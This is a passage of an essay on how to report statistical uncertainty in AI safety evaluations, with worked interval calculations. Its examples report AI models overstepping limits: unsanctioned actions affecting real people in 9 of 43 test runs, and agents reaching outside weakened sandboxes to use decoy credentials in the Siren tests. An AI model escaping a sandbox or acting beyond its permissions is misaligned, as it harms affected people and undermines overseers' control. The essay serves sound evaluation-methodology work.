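The wording of the result matters too. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, reports that internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling due to AI. That would be true whenever the interval's lower bound is below 2, even if the estimate were 2.5. If the data rule out a doubling, the report should say so and give the upper bound. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more careful, calling it "plausible" that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

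### What a reader needs to recompute the interval

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anyone can compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 10% to 36% from those two counts.

A percentage is less useful without the counts behind it, because the width of the interval depends on them. In a summary of its findings on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that some unwanted actions occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", a completion being one output of the model. Both 50 cases in a million completions and one case in 20,000 would give a rate of 0.005%, but the 95% interval would end at 0.007% for the first and at 0.028%, nearly three times the stated limit, for the second.

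The two counts are necessary but not sufficient. For 3 failures in 10,000 tests, the interval also depends on these choices:

| What to state | How it changes the result for 3 failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Method | The 95% interval ends at 0.088% with Clopper-Pearson and at 0.064% with the normal approximation |
| Confidence level | At 99% instead of 95%, the interval runs from 0.003% to 0.110% |
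| One or two sides | A one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.078% |
| Stopping rule | If the plan was to stop at the third failure, the exact interval ends at 0.072% |
| Number of comparisons | If this was the best of 20 networks, the interval needs 99.75% confidence |

The input distribution and the judge determine which probability the interval is about. Both matter a great deal in Siren, a test that O’Rahilly and Kaviani built at Anthropic and describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). They give a model routine tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and leave something useful outside. The newest Claude models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this rate fell to about 2% or less when the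 instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) lists three possible definitions: looking or reaching outside, using the decoy, and using the decoy in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario permits. By the last definition, the same models failed in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios.

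When a judge gives graded scores, the cut-off has the same effect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the judge scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and those at 0.75 or above count as harmful. The judge that Anthropic used to look for awareness of being tested scores transcripts from 1 to 10, and cheema quotes the rule that a transcript counts if it scores 6 or higher. Lowering the cut-off can raise the rate but never reduce it, and readers cannot adjust for the choice of cut-off without the scores.

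Sometimes a developer has a reason to withhold data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of research, because that evidence could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot repeat the analysis, but the table shows them which parts they have to take on trust.

### Labels and scales

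A range such as 0.3% to 1.5% could be a pair of hard bounds, a confidence interval or a credible interval. The difference matters if better evidence later puts p at 2%. If the range came from a proof, either the proof or the software has an error, or the input distribution has changed. If it was a 95% confidence interval, it may have missed the true value, as up to about 10 of the intervals in a document with 200 of them should be expected to do. If it was a credible interval, the prior may have been poor, which readers can judge only if the report states it.

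Researchers use "upper bound" both for bounds they have proved and for bounds they have estimated from samples. The terms "proved upper bound" and "95% upper confidence bound" are longer but clear.

The ± sign can also cause confusion. If a report gives a failure rate as 3.0% ± 0.5%, the 0.5% may be the standard error, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 4.0%, or it may be half the width of the 95% interval. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist that requires authors to explain what their error bars capture, how they computed them and what they assumed. The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to negative error rates, which the normal approximation produces for 3 failures in 10,000.

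For small probabilities, a report should give the interval's width relative to the estimate. An interval from 0.006% to 0.088% is less than a tenth of a percentage point wide, but its upper end is 14 times its lower end. It is more informative to say that p may be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to three times the estimate. On a chart, a logarithmic scale shows these ratios directly, because equal ratios take up equal lengths. Pass rates make ratios between failure probabilities hard to see, since 99.97% and 99.91% look almost identical even though the second network fails three times as often.

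A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so a chart needs a visible convention, such as an arrow, for intervals that start there. One chart in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* plots every estimate below one in a million as one in a million, with a note in the caption. Without that note, readers would take a query's estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² to be 200,000 times higher than it is.

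### Expected failures

Most people find a daily count of failures easier to picture than a probability such as 0.03%. An analyst can convert an interval to daily failures by multiplying both ends by the number of queries a day. If a network fails 3 of 10,000 tests and receives a million queries a day, the estimate is 300 failures a day, with a 95% interval of 62 to 877.

This interval is for the average number of failures per day, and actual counts also vary from day to day. If the average were exactly 300 and the failures were independent, about 95% of days would have between 266 and 334 failures.

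A test with no failures may look much less reassuring when the upper bound is converted to failures per day. With no failures in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.03%. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, this allows up to about 300,000 failures daily.

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* considers a million queries, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful response, and equates the two:

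1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε = 1.

The expected number of harmful responses per day is 1, but the left-hand side is the chance of at least one, which is 63%. The approximation works only when nε is well below 1.

Converting a failure rate into an expected number of failures makes sense only if the test inputs resemble those in use. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because the scenarios are designed to tempt the model. Multiplying such a rate by the number of tasks customers run would give a large and meaningless number. Rates from deliberately hard tests are better suited to comparing models.

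### Differences between models

To compare two models, an analyst needs an interval for the difference between their failure probabilities. As the comparison of robustness margins showed, two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. If the samples are independent and contain enough failures, an approximate 95% interval is

p̂_A − p̂_B ± 1.96 √( p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A + p̂_B(1 − p̂_B)/n_B ).

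In November 2026 Anthropic published rates for how often its models used credentials or files placed outside a weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, from more than 1,800 scenarios. The table shows the difference in percentage points between Mythos 5.2 and each of the other models, assuming the scenarios are independent.

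| Compared with Mythos 5.2 | Difference | 95% interval, 1,000 scenarios each | 95% interval, 1,800 scenarios each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 to 1.7 | −0.9 to 1.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Mythos 5 | 35.9 | 32.7 to 39.1 | 33.5 to 38.3 |

Sampling error cannot account for the improvement since Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 ranks above Opus 5.5 because it had about 56 failures and Opus 5.5 had about 59, so either model could be better by nearly a percentage point.

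To find how many scenarios would separate those two, set the half-width equal to the difference:

n = 1.96² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 59,500.

So the test would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model. Even then, if the true rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, the interval for the difference would exclude zero only about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below 0.2 points as above it. An 80% chance of excluding zero would require about 120,000 scenarios per model.

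Pairing can reduce these numbers. If both models face the same n scenarios, the ones in which both fail or both succeed cancel out. Let b be the number in which only model A fails and c the number in which only model B fails. The interval is then

(b − c)/n ± (1.96/n) √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ).

Suppose both models failed in the same 50 of 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 alone failed in 6 others, and Opus 5.5 alone failed in 9. Pairing the results then reduces the half-width of the interval for the difference from about 1.15 percentage points to 0.42, and the number of scenarios needed to separate the models from about 60,000 to about 8,000. If the models instead failed in mostly different scenarios, pairing would hardly help. Readers can't tell from the two failure percentages how much the failures overlap, so a report that compares models on the same inputs should also give b and c, the numbers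 of scenarios in which each model failed alone.

When scenarios share a setting, a difference between models can look more certain than it is. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios but only 26 sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios per sandbox. Among the four newest models, the highest and lowest rates of misaligned use are 1.6% and 0.6%. If the scenarios were independent, the confidence interval for that difference would run from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. A correlation of just 0.02 between results in the same sandbox would widen the interval enough to include zero.

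Small tests rarely support a ranking. In a table of cybersecurity results, R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* calls Mythos Preview "slightly ahead" of GPT-5.5 because it completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A 95% interval for the difference, built from Wilson's intervals for the two rates, runs from Mythos being 26 percentage points behind to 44 points ahead. A larger test in the same table gives a much narrower interval. Mythos produced working exploits for 157 of 898 software flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, which puts Mythos ahead by 0.8 to 7.5 points. However, the two models used different agent software, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

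The number of responses sampled per query can change how models rank. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a Llama model at first gave at least one harmful response to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 responses per query it had done so for more. Because the rate depends on the number of responses sampled per query, a report has to state that number beside it.

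### Advice from statisticians and NIST

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a sample from a larger population and recommends reporting a standard error beside every score, clustered if the questions come in related groups. To compare models, he advises analysing the paired differences question by question, and his example with two fictional models reports the difference in a separate column. He also recommends calculating beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. Sampling several answers per question reduces the noise, but he warns against lowering the model's temperature to reduce it. This warning is especially relevant to failure probabilities, because lowering the temperature changes p.

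The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation behind such error bars when samples are large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in small tests the approximation usually makes error bars much too narrow, and recommends other frequentist and Bayesian methods that are just as easy to apply.

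If a model fails on 5% of questions, a 30-question test will show no failures 21% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width. Overall, its intervals contain the true failure rate only about 78% of the time. The approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, so even a few hundred datapoints are too few when failures are rare. For the same reason, it did almost as badly with 10,000 draws at a p of 0.03%. Miller's advice on clustering and pairing applies whichever interval the analyst uses.

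The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on AI evaluation in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, it responds to evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly.

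A model's failure rate on a benchmark and its failure rate on the population from which the prompts came can have very different intervals. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts, and would fail on the same 30 every time. Its failure rate on the benchmark is exactly 3%, with no sampling error, but the 95% interval for the population is 2.0% to 4.3%. In its 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI computed intervals by resampling the model's attempts while treating the problems as fixed, and warned that this can understate the uncertainty for small datasets. Treating the problems as fixed is legitimate for a claim about the benchmark, but safety claims are seldom of that kind.

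Keller and colleagues recommend explicit statistical models, in particular generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the sum of one number for the neural network and one for the question, and the question numbers follow a normal distribution. Fitting it shows how much of the variation comes from the questions and which questions are hard. The approach is less convincing for rare failures. If 997 of 1,000 questions never produce a failure, the data contain almost no information about how those questions differ, and the result depends largely on the assumed normal distribution.

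Other NIST work is less advanced. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as setting out voluntary practices in three stages, the last of which is analysing and reporting results. In its account of the ARIA 0.1 pilot evaluation, NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the parts of its scoring method still under development.

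Developers report uncertainty unevenly. Some give counts from which readers can calculate an interval, as with the nine of 43 runs. Similarly, thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that 13 of 16 participants in one biology exercise thought their task would have been impossible in the time without the model, which gives an interval of 54% to 96%. By contrast, the summary of the Anthropic card for Opus 5.5 describes its election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". The phrase fairly describes the comparison as undecided, but it doesn't show whether the test could have detected a drop large enough to matter, as an interval for the difference would.

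### An example of a full report

A report can include all of this in a paragraph. Here is one for an imaginary chatbot, with a requirement that p be at most 0.05%:

> The team drew 10,000 queries at random from those that users sent in October and sampled one response to each at the deployed temperature. Three responses violated the specification, so the estimated failure probability is 0.03%, with a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval of 0.006% to 0.088%. At a million similar queries a day, that is an average of 62 to 877 failures a day. The required limit of 0.05% lies inside the interval, so the team cannot tell from this test whether the chatbot meets it and will not release the chatbot yet. An automated judge screened the responses, and two people confirmed each of the three failures. The interval does not allow for failures that the judge missed. The judge flagged 190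 of 200 known failures in a separate check, and correcting for that rate would raise the upper end to about 0.092%. The team chose the chatbot version, the specification and the sample size before the test and tested no other version. The plan allows one further test on 100,000 new queries. The chatbot will pass if people confirm no more than 34 of the responses that the judge flags as failures. If the judge detects at least 95% of failures, each test has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a chatbot that exceeds the limit, and the two tests together have at most a 5% chance.
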